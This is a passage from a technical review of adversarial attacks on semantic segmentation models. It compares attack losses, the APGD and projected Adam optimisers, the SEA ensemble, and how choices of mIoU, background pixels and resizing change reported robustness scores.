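| Jensen-Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 | 88.7 | 74.0 | 38.4 |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 | 88.8 | 73.1 | 34.6 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 | 89.2 | 73.8 | 31.5 |
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 | 88.7 | 72.8 | 30.7 |

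Cross-entropy lowers accuracy the least in 20 of the 21 settings. The exception is the robust VOC UPerNet at 4/255, where masking lowers it slightly less and all six losses are within half a point of each other. At 12/255, every alternative lowers accuracy by at least 14.7 points more than cross-entropy does.

The choice of loss also matters for weaker models, at budgets small enough to leave them some accuracy. On a DDC-AT PSPNet for VOC at 1/255, PGD on cross-entropy leaves 22.7% accuracy, while TsallisPGD leaves 2.3%. Even an undefended PSPNet keeps 13.2% at that budget after 300 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, but only 0.1% under TsallisPGD, so running PGD for hundreds of steps does not make up for a poor loss.

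The case for TsallisPGD over the best older losses is weaker. Matyasko and colleagues invented it, so its first place is weaker evidence than the same result from an outside group would be. They also selected its schedule using validation images from the same datasets, and describe no similar tuning for the other losses. Its lead over masked cross-entropy in accuracy never exceeds 2.0 points, and masked cross-entropy leads by 1.4 points in one setting. Average ranks don't show how small these gaps are, because a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as one of 10. For comparison, the paper's two sets of results for plain cross-entropy on three of the models differ by up to 1.6 points, without an explanation.

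Matyasko and colleagues had no such stake in the order of the five older losses, so that part of their comparison is more persuasive. Their ranking reverses one earlier result. Croce and colleagues found that the Jensen-Shannon loss beat CosPGD on accuracy in all 18 of their cases, but with the same optimiser CosPGD has the better average rank. For the robust VOC UPerNet at 12/255, the Jensen-Shannon figure is nearly the same in both studies (38.6% and 38.4%), while the CosPGD figure drops from 56.6% to 34.6%. This matches what Agnihotri and colleagues had measured with the softmax form and APGD.

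The results also suggest that the relative weights of pixels explain most of the difference between losses. CosPGD weights the two example pixels almost as Tsallis cross-entropy does at q = 0, and the Jensen-Shannon loss almost as it does at q = 0.5. Their scores on the robust VOC UPerNet are nearly identical as well:

| Loss | Correct pixel's weight ÷ wrong pixel's | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
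| CosPGD | 2.0 | 88.8 | 73.1 | 34.6 |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | 1.9 | 88.9 | 73.1 | 34.2 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.46 | 88.7 | 74.0 | 38.4 |
| Tsallis, q = 0.5 | 0.45 | 88.8 | 73.9 | 38.5 |

On the other two models with fixed-q results, the paired losses also give accuracies within about 2 points of each other. A new loss with a different formula but a similar weight curve would probably add little.

The comparison's mIoU ranking leaves out the class-balanced masked loss, the one loss designed for mIoU. Croce and colleagues tested that loss on the same three types of robust model, with the same kind of optimiser and number of iterations, so their results allow an indirect comparison. The two studies' mIoU scores for ordinary masking agree to within 0.2 points in eight of nine settings. In seven of the nine, the balanced loss left a lower mIoU than TsallisPGD did. On the ADE20K Segmenter at 8/255, for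 example, the balanced loss left 5.6% and TsallisPGD left 7.6%.

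## Adaptive steps, restarts and attack ensembles

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, even when the loss stops rising. A better optimiser can produce a much stronger attack from the same loss. Running several attacks and keeping the most damaging result for each image lowers the model's score further.

### APGD

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced APGD (Auto-PGD) for image classifiers in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. APGD starts with large steps to explore the whole perturbation budget and shortens them when progress stalls. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

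After a plain first step, each update has two parts:

z = clip( Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)) ) )

xₜ₊₁ = clip( Π( xₜ + 0.75 · (z − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) ) )

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous change as momentum. The step size α starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range. Ordinary PGD with such a large step could only move a colour value between the two ends of its range, but momentum also allows positions in between. Suppose the first step raises a value by ε and the gradient then reverses. PGD would move the value to −ε, measured from its original level, while APGD moves it to ε − 1.5ε + 0.25ε = −0.25ε.

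At fixed checkpoints, APGD tests whether to halve α. In a run of 100 iterations they come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the later stages allow more frequent changes. APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

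The second condition detects cycles. If three small rises and one large drop keep repeating, 75% of the updates raise the loss, but the loss doesn't increase overall.

After halving α, APGD continues from the image with the highest loss so far. If it halves α at all eight checkpoints, the step size falls from 2ε to ε/128, or from 16 grey levels to 1/16 of a grey level at a budget of 8/255.

The checkpoints scale with the length of the run, so the first 100 iterations of a 300-iteration run differ from a 100-iteration run. The longer run has passed only one checkpoint by then, at iteration 66. Croce and Hein observed that longer runs raise the loss more slowly at first but end higher. Plotting APGD's score against the number of iterations therefore requires a separate run for each point.

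On image classifiers, APGD was usually slightly better than PGD. Croce and Hein attacked 43 models with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum). With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the PGD version that was most often the strongest. Switching APGD to a loss based on ratios of logit differences made a larger difference, lowering the average to 48.53%. APGD did worse than PGD mainly on models with masked gradients, where PGD's largest step size worked best.

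APGD measures progress by the loss, which is a problem for attacks whose loss function changes during the run. In TsallisPGD, the parameter q rises from −2 to 1, so a pixel with a probability of 0.5 for its correct class has a loss of 0.29 at the start and 0.69 at the end, even if the image stays the same. APGD may count this increase as progress and keep a large step size when the attack has stalled. SegPGD's changing weights can have a similar effect. Matyasko and colleagues ran both attacks with APGD and describe no correction for this.

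### Projected Adam

Halmosi and colleagues use a different adaptive method. Adam, an optimiser common in training neural networks, keeps two running averages for each colour value: m, the average of its gradient, and v, the average of its squared gradient. It then moves the value by

α · m / √v

If the gradient stays the same from step to step, this ratio is close to 1 and the colour value moves by almost the full α. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m is close to zero and the colour value barely moves. APGD has one step size for the whole image, whereas Adam in effect has one for every colour value.

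After each update, their attack projects the perturbation back onto the budget, as PGD does. They run 200 iterations with α = 2/255, a quarter of their budget of 8/255. They also use AMSGrad, a variant that replaces v with the largest v so far, so that a few small gradients can't make the steps long again.

Halmosi and colleagues combine projected Adam with two losses, ordinary cross-entropy and the cosine similarity between the logits and the correct answer. The attack minimises the cosine similarity directly, whereas CosPGD uses a cosine only to weight the cross-entropy. They did not run APGD and projected Adam on the same loss, so their results don't show which is the better optimiser.

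### Radius reduction and restarts

In early experiments, Croce and colleagues found that APGD sometimes got stuck on segmentation models whatever loss they used, although larger budgets eventually drove accuracy to zero. They therefore start the attack with a larger budget and shrink it in stages, a method they call progressive radius reduction. It splits the iterations in the ratio 3:3:4, taken from earlier work on classifiers. For a run of 300 iterations at a budget of 8/255, the stages are:

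| Stage | Iterations | Budget | At ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 2ε | 16/255 |
| 2 | 90 | 1.5ε | 12/255 |
| 3 | 120 | ε | 8/255 |

Each stage starts from the previous stage's result, projected onto the new budget. For example, if the second budget is 12 grey levels, a colour value that the first stage raised by 15 starts the second stage raised by 12, while a value lowered by 3 keeps its change. The final image stays within ε, so the score can be compared with that of any other attack at that budget.

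Random restarts are a more familiar way to escape a bad starting point. The attacker runs the same attack from several random points and keeps the most damaging result for each image. Croce and colleagues compared three ways to spend 300 iterations on the robust VOC UPerNet: one run at the real budget throughout, three restarts of 100 iterations each, and one run with radius reduction. They tested each of their three losses, and the worst case over all three, at 8/255 and 12/255. Radius reduction left the lowest accuracy in almost every case and the lowest mIoU in every case, with especially large improvements at 12/255. Only the last 120 iterations of a radius-reduction run search within the real budget, so the better starting point more than made up for the shorter search.

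Restarts also seem to help little on this model because different starting points lead to similar scores. When Croce and colleagues repeated their evaluation with three random seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.4 points for any single attack. Results on individual images could still vary more than the average, and restarts would exploit that variation. The comparison covers only one model, so restarts might help more on others.

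### How the optimiser changes the ranking of attacks

Croce and colleagues used APGD and radius reduction only for their own losses, but Matyasko and colleagues later also used them for SegPGD and CosPGD. Each table entry gives pixel accuracy (%) at 12/255, first from Croce and colleagues, then from Matyasko and colleagues.

| Model | CosPGD | SegPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Masked cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
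| UPerNet, VOC | 56.6 → 34.6 | 45.3 → 35.9 | 38.6 → 38.4 | 31.5 → 31.5 |
| UPerNet, ADE20K | 19.5 → 3.9 | 5.5 → 5.3 | 5.2 → 4.8 | 3.7 → 3.4 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | 25.6 → 9.6 | 17.4 → 10.4 | 11.2 → 10.7 | 10.5 → 9.8 |

Both papers ran the Jensen-Shannon and masked losses with the stronger optimiser, and the scores for these losses hardly change between the papers. CosPGD is much stronger in the later paper than in the earlier one on all three models, and SegPGD is much stronger on two of them. On the VOC UPerNet, SegPGD was 6.7 points weaker than the Jensen-Shannon loss in the earlier paper but is 2.5 points stronger in the later one.

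The ranking of SegPGD and CosPGD also differs between the two papers. SegPGD left lower accuracy in all 18 combinations of model and budget in the earlier paper, while CosPGD left lower accuracy in 17 of 21 in the later one, with one tie.

Results can be compared across the two papers only if both groups attacked the same models, and they appear to have done so. Matyasko and colleagues report 92.7% accuracy and 75.2% mIoU for the VOC UPerNet on unattacked images. Croce and colleagues give the same figures in their table of trained models, although their attack comparison lists the mIoU as 75.9%. On ADE20K, the unattacked scores agree to within 0.1 points. Accuracy under the Jensen-Shannon and masked losses also agrees to within 0.7 points on all three models at 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255, which would be unlikely with different models or images.

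The optimiser explains only part of the change for CosPGD. On the VOC UPerNet, it accounts for about 9 of the 22 points, close to the 9.4 that SegPGD gained, and the switch from a sigmoid to a softmax accounts for the rest. On the ADE20K UPerNet, SegPGD gained only 0.2 points and CosPGD gained 15.6, so the switch was probably the main cause there.

Part of SegPGD's gain may also come from a poor step size in the earlier test, since Croce and colleagues had tuned PGD at 8/255 but not at 12/255. At 8/255, the better optimiser lowered accuracy under SegPGD by only 1.2 points on the VOC UPerNet, 0.1 on the ADE20K UPerNet and 4.2 on Segmenter. A well-tuned PGD might therefore have come closer to APGD at 12/255. The effects of APGD and radius reduction cannot be separated using the two papers' results, because both were introduced at the same time.

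### The Segmentation Ensemble Attack

Even with the same optimiser, the best loss depends on the model, the budget and the score, so an attack ensemble is useful because it doesn't require choosing one loss in advance. Croce and Hein built the first widely used ensemble for classifiers, AutoAttack. It combines two versions of APGD with FAB, another gradient-based attack, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs. They tested it on more than 50 models from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than reported for all but two, with a difference of more than 10 points for 13 models.

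Croce and colleagues built the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) on the same idea. It runs APGD with radius reduction for 300 iterations on each of three losses: the Jensen-Shannon divergence, masked cross-entropy and its class-balanced version. This takes about 900 forward-backward passes per image, three times as many as a single attack.

An ensemble is less powerful for segmentation than for classification in one respect, because it cannot combine partial successes. If one attack fools the model on the left half of an image and another on the right half, the ensemble can still use only one of the two perturbations. In classification, this does not matter because one successful attack on an image is enough.

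Croce and colleagues also ran the losses in pairs on the robust VOC UPerNet. Each entry gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU, both in per cent.

| Losses | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked + balanced masked | 88.8 / 65.1 | 73.2 / 35.1 | 31.6 / 5.6 |
| Masked + Jensen-Shannon | 88.6 / 64.9 | 72.2 / 35.2 | 29.4 / 6.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon + balanced masked | 88.8 / 64.9 | 73.0 / 34.7 | 32.6 / 5.6 |
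| All three (SEA) | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

At 4/255, SEA lowers accuracy only 0.1 points more than the Jensen-Shannon loss alone, so the other two runs add almost nothing. At 12/255, it lowers accuracy 3.4 points more than the best single loss. The balanced loss targets mIoU, but adding it to the other two also lowers accuracy by 1.3 points at this budget. It must therefore be the most damaging of the three on some images, even though average accuracy under it is 5.4 points higher than under ordinary masking.

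Small differences in the table may be noise. The masked and balanced pair leaves 31.6% accuracy at 12/255, while masked cross-entropy alone leaves 31.5%. Adding a second attack to the same run cannot raise accuracy, so the two figures probably come from different runs.

Adding different attacks helps more than raising the number of iterations from 300 to 500, which gains only about 0.1 points. Matyasko and colleagues combined several versions of Tsallis cross-entropy, each with a fixed q, and lowered accuracy on the same UPerNet at 12/255 to 27.2%. The best single q lowered it to 31.5%, and TsallisPGD to 30.7%. Their combination leaves slightly lower accuracy than SEA but higher mIoU (7.3% against 5.5%), probably because none of its losses accounts for class size.

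The later results also reduce SEA's apparent advantage over older attacks. On this model at 12/255, SEA's lead over CosPGD shrinks from 28.5 points to 6.5 when CosPGD uses the softmax and the better optimiser, and its lead over SegPGD shrinks from 17.2 points to 7.8. SEA still uses three times as many iterations as either attack.

Unlike AutoAttack, SEA does not include a gradient-free attack. Croce and colleagues left this for future work because developing an efficient gradient-free attack for segmentation is a separate research problem. They acknowledge that SEA may overestimate the robustness of defences that rely on gradient masking, but consider this unlikely for adversarially trained models.

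As a partial check for gradient masking, they computed perturbations on two less robust Segmenter models and applied them to the robust ADE20K model. If the robust model's gradients were uninformative, these perturbations might do more damage than those computed on the robust model itself. At 8/255, the robust model kept 68.6% accuracy against perturbations from a normally trained Segmenter and 63.1% against those from an adversarially trained one, compared with 33.3% under SEA. This is only weak evidence against severe masking, because perturbations often lose much of their effect on a different model.

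### Choosing the worst result for mIoU

For accuracy, an ensemble simply keeps the perturbation with the fewest correct pixels for each image. This rule can fail for standard mIoU, which pools pixel counts over the whole test set. Take a test set of two images and two classes. The first image has 990 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels. The second has 990 pedestrian pixels, all labelled correctly. Two attacks on the first image are available:

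| Attack on the first image | mIoU of that image | Pooled mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| A: turns all 10 pedestrian pixels into road | 49.5% | 99.0% |
| B: turns 90 road pixels into pedestrian | 50.5% | 91.3% |

Attack A looks slightly stronger on the first image alone because it removes a whole class. It hardly affects the pooled score, since the second image has many correctly labelled pedestrian pixels. Choosing the worst result for each image would select A and miss most of the possible damage to the pooled score.

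Checking every combination is impossible. With three attacks and the 1,449 validation images of VOC, there are 3¹⁴⁴⁹ combinations, a number with 692 digits. Croce and colleagues use a greedy search instead:

1. Find the single attack that leaves the lowest mIoU on the whole test set, and select it for every image.
2. Go through the images in random order. For each one, switch to another attack if that lowers the pooled mIoU.
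3. Repeat step 2 until a full round brings no improvement.

The search usually ends after 5 to 10 rounds. It takes little compute because it uses only the pixel counts for each image and attack and doesn't rerun the model. It may miss the best combination, but it cannot end with a higher mIoU than the best single attack. SEA selects separately for accuracy, so its accuracy and mIoU scores can come from different sets of perturbed images.

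Halmosi and colleagues select the perturbation with the lowest mIoU on each image, even when they report pooled mIoU. On a PSPNet for VOC trained only on PGD-attacked images, their ensemble reduces pooled mIoU to 5.37%, although one of its attacks alone reduces it to 5.34%. A greedy search that started from the best single attack would have avoided this 0.03-point gap.

### A set of ten attacks

Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks on every image at 8/255:

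- two projected Adam attacks, with cross-entropy and with cosine similarity
- four attacks from the 2023 preprint version of SEA
- four minimum-norm attacks (ALMA prox, PDPGD and DAG with two step sizes), with their perturbations shrunk to fit the budget

The preprint version of SEA has the Jensen-Shannon and masked losses but not the class-balanced one. Its other two losses are a "balanced" cross-entropy, which weights correct and wrong pixels as SegPGD does, and a masked spherical loss, which scales each pixel's logits to unit length and then lowers the correct class's logit. The six fixed-budget attacks alone need about 1,600 forward-backward passes per image.

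The table gives image-wise mIoU (%) for three DeepLabv3 models on Cityscapes. The two robust models saw only attacked images during training.

| Attack | Normal training | PGD training | SegPGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.18 | 33.37 | 32.68 |
| Projected Adam, cross-entropy | 1.39 | 20.66 | 23.11 |
| Projected Adam, cosine | 0.00 | 22.58 | 25.40 |
| SEA, Jensen-Shannon | 0.67 | 17.15 | 25.14 |
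| SEA, masked cross-entropy | 1.51 | 18.13 | 26.23 |
| SEA, masked spherical | 1.53 | 20.95 | 28.41 |
| SEA, balanced cross-entropy | 1.73 | 17.74 | 25.48 |
| ALMA prox | 1.87 | 30.86 | 30.53 |
| PDPGD | 1.48 | 32.34 | 31.87 |
| DAG, step size 0.001 | 5.48 | 33.51 | 32.80 |
| DAG, step size 0.003 | 1.04 | 33.51 | 32.80 |
| All ten | 0.00 | 15.86 | 21.82 |

The strongest attack is different in each column. Projected Adam with the cosine loss reduces the normal model's score to zero but is the weakest of the six fixed-budget attacks on the PGD-trained model. On both robust models, the full set of attacks lowers the score 1.29 points further than the best single attack.

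Projected Adam with plain cross-entropy is the strongest attack on the SegPGD-trained model. Yet when Matyasko and colleagues used the same optimiser for every loss, cross-entropy was almost always the weakest. Differences in the optimiser, model or score could explain the discrepancy. Training against SegPGD may also have made the model more resistant to attacks that reweight pixels in a similar way. Leaving cross-entropy out of the ensemble because it is weak on average would have made this model look more robust.

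The minimum-norm attacks barely lower the scores of the two robust models. Once shrunk to the budget, the perturbations from both versions of DAG even leave scores slightly higher than on unattacked images. On the normal model, though, DAG with the larger step size is the third strongest of the ten attacks.

The main paper is the better source for checking these figures, because its supplement repeats the same scores with most of the attack names shifted to other rows, which makes DAG look like one of the strongest attacks. The names in the main paper fit Halmosi and colleagues' description of projected Adam with the cosine loss as usually the best single attack on normal models.

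They also counted how often each attack was the most damaging one on an image. The counts differed greatly between models and datasets. In many of the tests, the projected Adam attacks were the most damaging on most images, but the models of Croce and colleagues were most vulnerable to the SEA attacks.

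## How the robustness score is computed

Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks on the robust VOC UPerNet of Croce and colleagues at 8/255. One attack left the model with 73.3% pixel accuracy, 33.9% pooled mIoU and 13.8% image-wise mIoU, all computed from the same perturbed images. Leaving out background pixels changes the three scores to 57.4%, 46.2% and 8.9%. Two papers could therefore report scores that differ by a factor of eight for the same attack on the same model.

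### Pooled and image-wise mIoU

Standard mIoU pools pixel counts over the test set, while image-wise mIoU averages the scores of individual images. Suppose one image shows a dog of 500 pixels and another a dog of 20 pixels, and the model produces no false positives. Before an attack, it correctly labels 480 pixels of the large dog and all 20 of the small one. The IoU for dogs is 500/520, or 96%, when pooled and (96% + 100%)/2 = 98% when averaged over images. If the attack makes the model miss only the small dog, the pooled IoU falls by 4 points to 480/520, or 92%, while the image-wise average falls by 50 points to (96% + 0%)/2 = 48%.

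Halmosi and colleagues define image-wise mIoU as

(1/(N·C)) Σₙ Σ꜀ TP/(TP + FP + FN)

where N is the number of images, C is the number of classes, and the pixel counts come from image n alone. The formula leaves open what to do with a class that is absent from an image, for which the ratio is 0/0. If absent classes counted as 0, a VOC image with only background and a dog could score at most 2/21, or about 10%. If they counted as 1, the same image would score about 90% even if the model swapped the two labels everywhere. The published scores range from 0% to 77%, so they probably average only over classes that occur in the image.

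The score also depends on whether a class counts as occurring when only the model predicts it. If it does, a single stray pixel predicted as cat adds a zero to the average and cuts the score of an image containing only background and dog from, say, 90% to 60%.

### Evidence for a size bias

The table shows scores (%) before and after the full set of ten attacks at 8/255. Both PSPNets saw only attacked images during training.

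| VOC model | Pixel accuracy | Pooled mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust UPerNet | 92.75 → 71.84 | 72.09 → 32.79 | 74.07 → 13.20 |
| Larger robust UPerNet | 93.10 → 70.57 | 73.53 → 32.66 | 75.11 → 12.89 |
| PSPNet, PGD training | 79.26 → 39.25 | 24.31 → 5.37 | 37.01 → 11.35 |
| PSPNet, SegPGD training | 79.12 → 46.15 | 23.27 → 5.88 | 36.10 → 13.31 |

Under attack, the robust UPerNet scores 27 points higher than the SegPGD-trained PSPNet in pooled mIoU, but the two are level in image-wise mIoU. An image-wise average of 13% could come from low scores on every image or high scores on a few, so Halmosi and colleagues also plotted the scores of single images. The larger UPerNet and the SegPGD-trained PSPNet had very similar distributions under attack, with very low scores on many images.

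They attribute this to a size bias, in which the UPerNets learn to be more robust on large objects at the expense of small ones. In their example, a pair of bird photographs, the attacks erase the small birds from the predictions, while the large bird is better preserved, especially with the UPerNet.

However, results in the paper's supplement weaken the numerical evidence. The weakest attack on the robust UPerNet lowers accuracy only from 92.75% to 92.37% and pooled mIoU only from 72.09% to 69.07%, but it lowers image-wise mIoU from 74.07% to 20.02%. On the PGD-trained PSPNet, the same attack lowers image-wise mIoU only from 37.01% to 33.30%.

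Halmosi and colleagues do not explain the collapse. Stray pixels could cause it if a class counts as present in an image whenever it is predicted there, but a typical two-class image would need about five stray classes for the score to fall this far. Alternatively, the clean and attacked scores may have been calculated slightly differently. In either case, most of the drop from 74% to 13% happens under an attack that leaves nearly all labels intact, so the loss of whole small objects can't explain it. From the weakest attack to the full set of attacks, image-wise mIoU falls by about a third and pooled mIoU by more than half, the opposite of what we would expect from a size bias.

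The bird photographs are still evidence of a size bias, which is plausible because small objects add few pixels to the training loss. A direct test would group objects by area and count the pixels in each group that the model still labels correctly. Halmosi and colleagues did not report such a test.

### Background and void pixels

Background makes up 74% of the pixels in the VOC validation set, according to Halmosi and colleagues. A program that labelled every pixel as background would have 74% pixel accuracy under any attack, more than the robust UPerNet's 71.8%. Its pooled mIoU would be only 3.5%, because 20 of the 21 classes would score zero. If every image contained one object class, its image-wise mIoU would be about 37%, as high as the PGD-trained PSPNet's on clean images.

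Counting only object pixels exposes models that rely on the background. The entries show pixel accuracy as a percentage before and after the ten attacks.

| VOC model | Background counted | Background left out |
|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, PGD training | 79.26 → 39.25 | 40.59 → 8.15 |
| PSPNet, SegPGD training | 79.12 → 46.15 | 38.46 → 9.06 |
| Robust UPerNet | 92.75 → 71.84 | 86.39 → 52.99 |
| Larger robust UPerNet | 93.10 → 70.57 | 88.53 → 55.50 |

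The PGD-trained PSPNet labels only 41% of object pixels correctly even without an attack. Its overall accuracy of 79% implies about 93% on the background. Under attack, the larger UPerNet is 1.3 points behind the smaller one when background pixels are counted, but 2.5 points ahead when they are excluded.

Leaving out background can raise mIoU as well as lower it. If a model correctly labels 80 of a dog's 100 pixels but also labels 40 background pixels as dog, the IoU is 80/140, or 57%. Leaving out the background pixels removes those 40 false positives and raises the IoU to 80%. This probably explains why the robust UPerNet's pooled mIoU under attack rises from 32.8% to 43.1% when Halmosi and colleagues leave out background.

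Their image-wise mIoU instead falls from 13.2% to 7.3%, perhaps partly because of how it is calculated. Without an attack, a normally trained PSPNet labels 87.6% of object pixels correctly, yet its image-wise mIoU without background is only 43.4%. That is close to half of 87.6%, as one would expect if the background class were still included in each image's average with a score of zero. Halmosi and colleagues state that they leave out the background's IoU, so the cause of the low score is unclear.

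Croce and colleagues argue for including the background class in both training and testing. Researchers commonly leave it out of both, but a real attacker has no reason to target only the pixels of labelled objects. A test that ignores background would miss a harmful attack that fills an empty road with false pedestrians.

Training with background as an extra class has little effect on scores for the other classes. On ADE20K, Croce and colleagues scored two normally trained UPerNet models on the same 150 object classes. The one trained on those classes alone reached 80.4% accuracy and 43.8% mIoU, and the one trained with background as class 151 reached 80.2% and 43.8%. With adversarial training, the scores were 76.6% and 37.8% without the background class and 76.4% and 37.5% with it.

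Counting background in the test makes a larger difference. It lowered the 151-class model's clean scores to 75.5% accuracy and 41.1% mIoU, but on VOC it raises clean accuracy. Papers therefore need to state how they treated background even for clean scores.

The argument of Croce and colleagues is a good reason to attack and train on all pixels, but a less convincing reason to report only the score over all pixels, because on VOC that score can hide the loss of most objects. Reporting accuracy with and without background requires no extra attacks and shows failures on both background and objects.

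Void pixels have no valid label, so nobody can say whether a prediction there is right. Halmosi and colleagues exclude them from training, attacks and scores on Cityscapes. An attack may still change the colours of void pixels, which can affect the predicted labels of nearby pixels.

The attack and the score should also use the same mask. On VOC, the six fixed-budget attacks of Halmosi and colleagues tried to change background pixels, but their four minimum-norm attacks ignored those pixels. Scores that count background therefore understate the damage those four could have done.

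### Crops and resizing

According to Halmosi and colleagues, Croce and colleagues resize each VOC image to 512 by 512 pixels and attack only the central 473 by 473 crop. The crop keeps 85% of the area, so the test omits objects at the edges. Resizing to a square also distorts most photographs. For example, a 500 by 375 image becomes a third taller relative to its width.

Halmosi and colleagues keep each image's proportions and attack the whole image. In their test, the robust UPerNet has 92.75% clean accuracy and 72.09% pooled mIoU. Croce and colleagues report nearly the same accuracy but 75% to 76% mIoU. Halmosi and colleagues' image preparation seems to lower mIoU by 3 to 4 points without lowering accuracy.

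Halmosi and colleagues state in the paper that they scale the longer side of each VOC image to 512 pixels, but in the supplement they state that they scale the shorter side, so the image size is unclear. A 500 by 375 image would become 512 by 384 under the first description and 683 by 512 under the second, which gives 1.8 times as many pixels.

The order of resizing and attacking matters because resizing can weaken a perturbation. For example, if an attack raises one pixel by 8 grey levels and lowers its neighbour by 8, the two changes cancel when the evaluation halves the image by averaging those pixels. Attacking the image after resizing avoids this loss, but the result only describes an attacker who controls the model's input directly. To test an attacker who can change only the original file, the evaluation should treat resizing as part of the model and compute gradients through it. None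 of these groups measured how much the order changes the score.

### Sliding windows, mirroring and several scales

In sliding-window inference, a segmentation model processes an image in overlapping tiles and averages its predictions where the tiles overlap. Halmosi and colleagues report that both Gu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues evaluate their models this way. On clean images, both groups also process a mirrored copy, mirror the prediction back and average it with the original prediction.

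These methods raise the scores. The DDC-AT PSPNet has 75.9% clean mIoU on VOC in the tests by Gu and colleagues but 67.5% in those by Halmosi and colleagues, who process the whole image once. On Cityscapes the figures are 71.9% and 63.9%. The earlier *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Halmosi and Jelasity, 2023) reported 71.7% for the DDC-AT PSPNet on Cityscapes. The later test also halved the size of the Cityscapes images, which may account for part of the difference. Halmosi and colleagues write that they can reproduce the published values with the original methods, so the gap comes from the evaluation rather than the model.

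Mirroring only the clean images makes the attack look more damaging than it is, because only the clean score benefits from averaging. When overlapping tiles are attacked separately, a pixel in two tiles can receive two different perturbations, so there may be no single attacked image that gives the reported score. Halmosi and Jelasity processed their attacked images in non-overlapping blocks, which avoids this conflict but left visible artefacts at the block edges.

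Multi-scale inference, which averages predictions made at several image sizes, requires the same care. If the attack uses the gradient at one size but the test averages predictions at three, the attack is optimized against a different model from the one being tested, and the robustness score will probably be too high. With three sizes and a mirrored copy of each, attacking the full average takes six forward-backward passes per PGD step instead of one. None of the studies discussed here isolates the effect of multi-scale inference on a robustness score.

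### Correct labels or the model's own predictions

An attack can push predictions away from the correct labels or from the model's own predictions on the clean image. Halmosi and colleagues' general formula for minimum-norm attacks compares attacked predictions with clean ones, while Halmosi and Jelasity count errors against the correct labels.

Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 pixels correctly. An attack makes 30 of those 80 wrong and corrects 5 of the other 20, so accuracy falls from 80% to 55%. If the remaining 15 wrong pixels keep their labels, the model's agreement with its clean prediction falls from 100% to 65%. Agreement counts the 5 corrections as damage and the 15 unchanged errors as successes.

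Using the model's predictions as labels requires no annotation, so an operator can test a system on its own camera images. It also changes how the attack behaves. With averaged cross-entropy and correct labels, pixels that were wrong before the attack can dominate the first steps, whereas every pixel starts out "correct" when the labels are the model's own predictions. None of these groups compared the two options on the same model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

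### Absolute and relative scores

A paper can report the attacked score itself or divide it by the clean score. Halmosi and Jelasity trained three PSPNets on Cityscapes using only attacked images. They generated these images with PGD for one model, two-step CIRA+ for another and three-step CIRA+ for the third. CIRA+ raises the cross-entropy and pushes the backbone's internal features towards a random vector. The table gives the mIoU of the PGD-trained model and the three-step CIRA+ model before and after a 120-step projected Adam attack at ε = 0.03.

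| Training attack | Unattacked (%) | Attacked (%) | Attacked ÷ unattacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.47 | 11.19 | 26% |
| CIRA+, three steps | 54.88 | 10.02 | 18% |

The attacked scores differ by only 1.2 points, but the ratio makes the PGD-trained model look considerably more robust. Most of that advantage comes from its lower clean score. The drop in points has the same bias. It is 31 for the PGD-trained model and 45 for the other. A program that labels every pixel as background has a perfect ratio of 100% and a drop of zero.

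Both scores in a ratio must also use the same kind of average. Halmosi and Jelasity also give a worst-case score over all their attacks, which they describe as the average of each image's lowest score. Their clean scores appear to be pooled, so dividing the worst-case score by a clean score would mix two kinds of average.

Relative scores are more useful for comparing results across datasets of different difficulty. At 4/255, the robust UPerNets of Croce and colleagues score 64.9% mIoU on VOC and 17.2% on ADE20K. Part of the gap exists because ADE20K is harder even without an attack. But the attack also does more relative damage on ADE20K, where the model keeps only 54% of its clean score, compared with 86% on VOC.

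### Tests on part of the data

Strong attacks take a lot of computation, so researchers sometimes run them on a sample of the test images. Croce and colleagues used the full validation sets to evaluate their robust models but only 160 random VOC images to compare their attacks with ALMA prox.

The standard error of an image-wise average shrinks with the square root of the number of images. If single-image scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error would be 2.4 points for 160 images and 0.8 for all 1,449 VOC validation images. A gap of 2 points between models tested on different samples of 160 could then easily be due to chance. Testing both models on the same images makes the gap less uncertain, because an image that is hard for one model is often hard for the other.

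Pooled mIoU can be less stable on a small sample. With 20 object classes and 160 images, some classes may appear in only a few images, and one large object can determine most of a class's IoU. That class still counts for 1/21 of the mean, as much as a class with hundreds of examples.

### Choosing a measure

Different questions call for different scores:

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
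| How much of the scene can an attacker spoil? | Pixel accuracy over all labelled pixels |
| Do objects survive, or only the background? | Pixel accuracy on object pixels |
| Does the model still recognise every class, including rare ones? | Pooled mIoU, with the IoU of each class |
| How badly does the attack damage individual images? | Image-wise mIoU, with its distribution |
| How stable are predictions on unlabelled images? | Share of pixels that keep their clean label |
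| How does the relative loss compare across datasets? | Attacked score divided by clean score, with both scores shown |

Pooled mIoU is usually the only option for comparisons with earlier work, because most papers report it. It is a poor guide to whether an attack can make the model miss one distant pedestrian in a street scene. To measure that, one can count the pedestrians of each size that the model still finds under attack.

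## Robust models re-tested with stronger attacks

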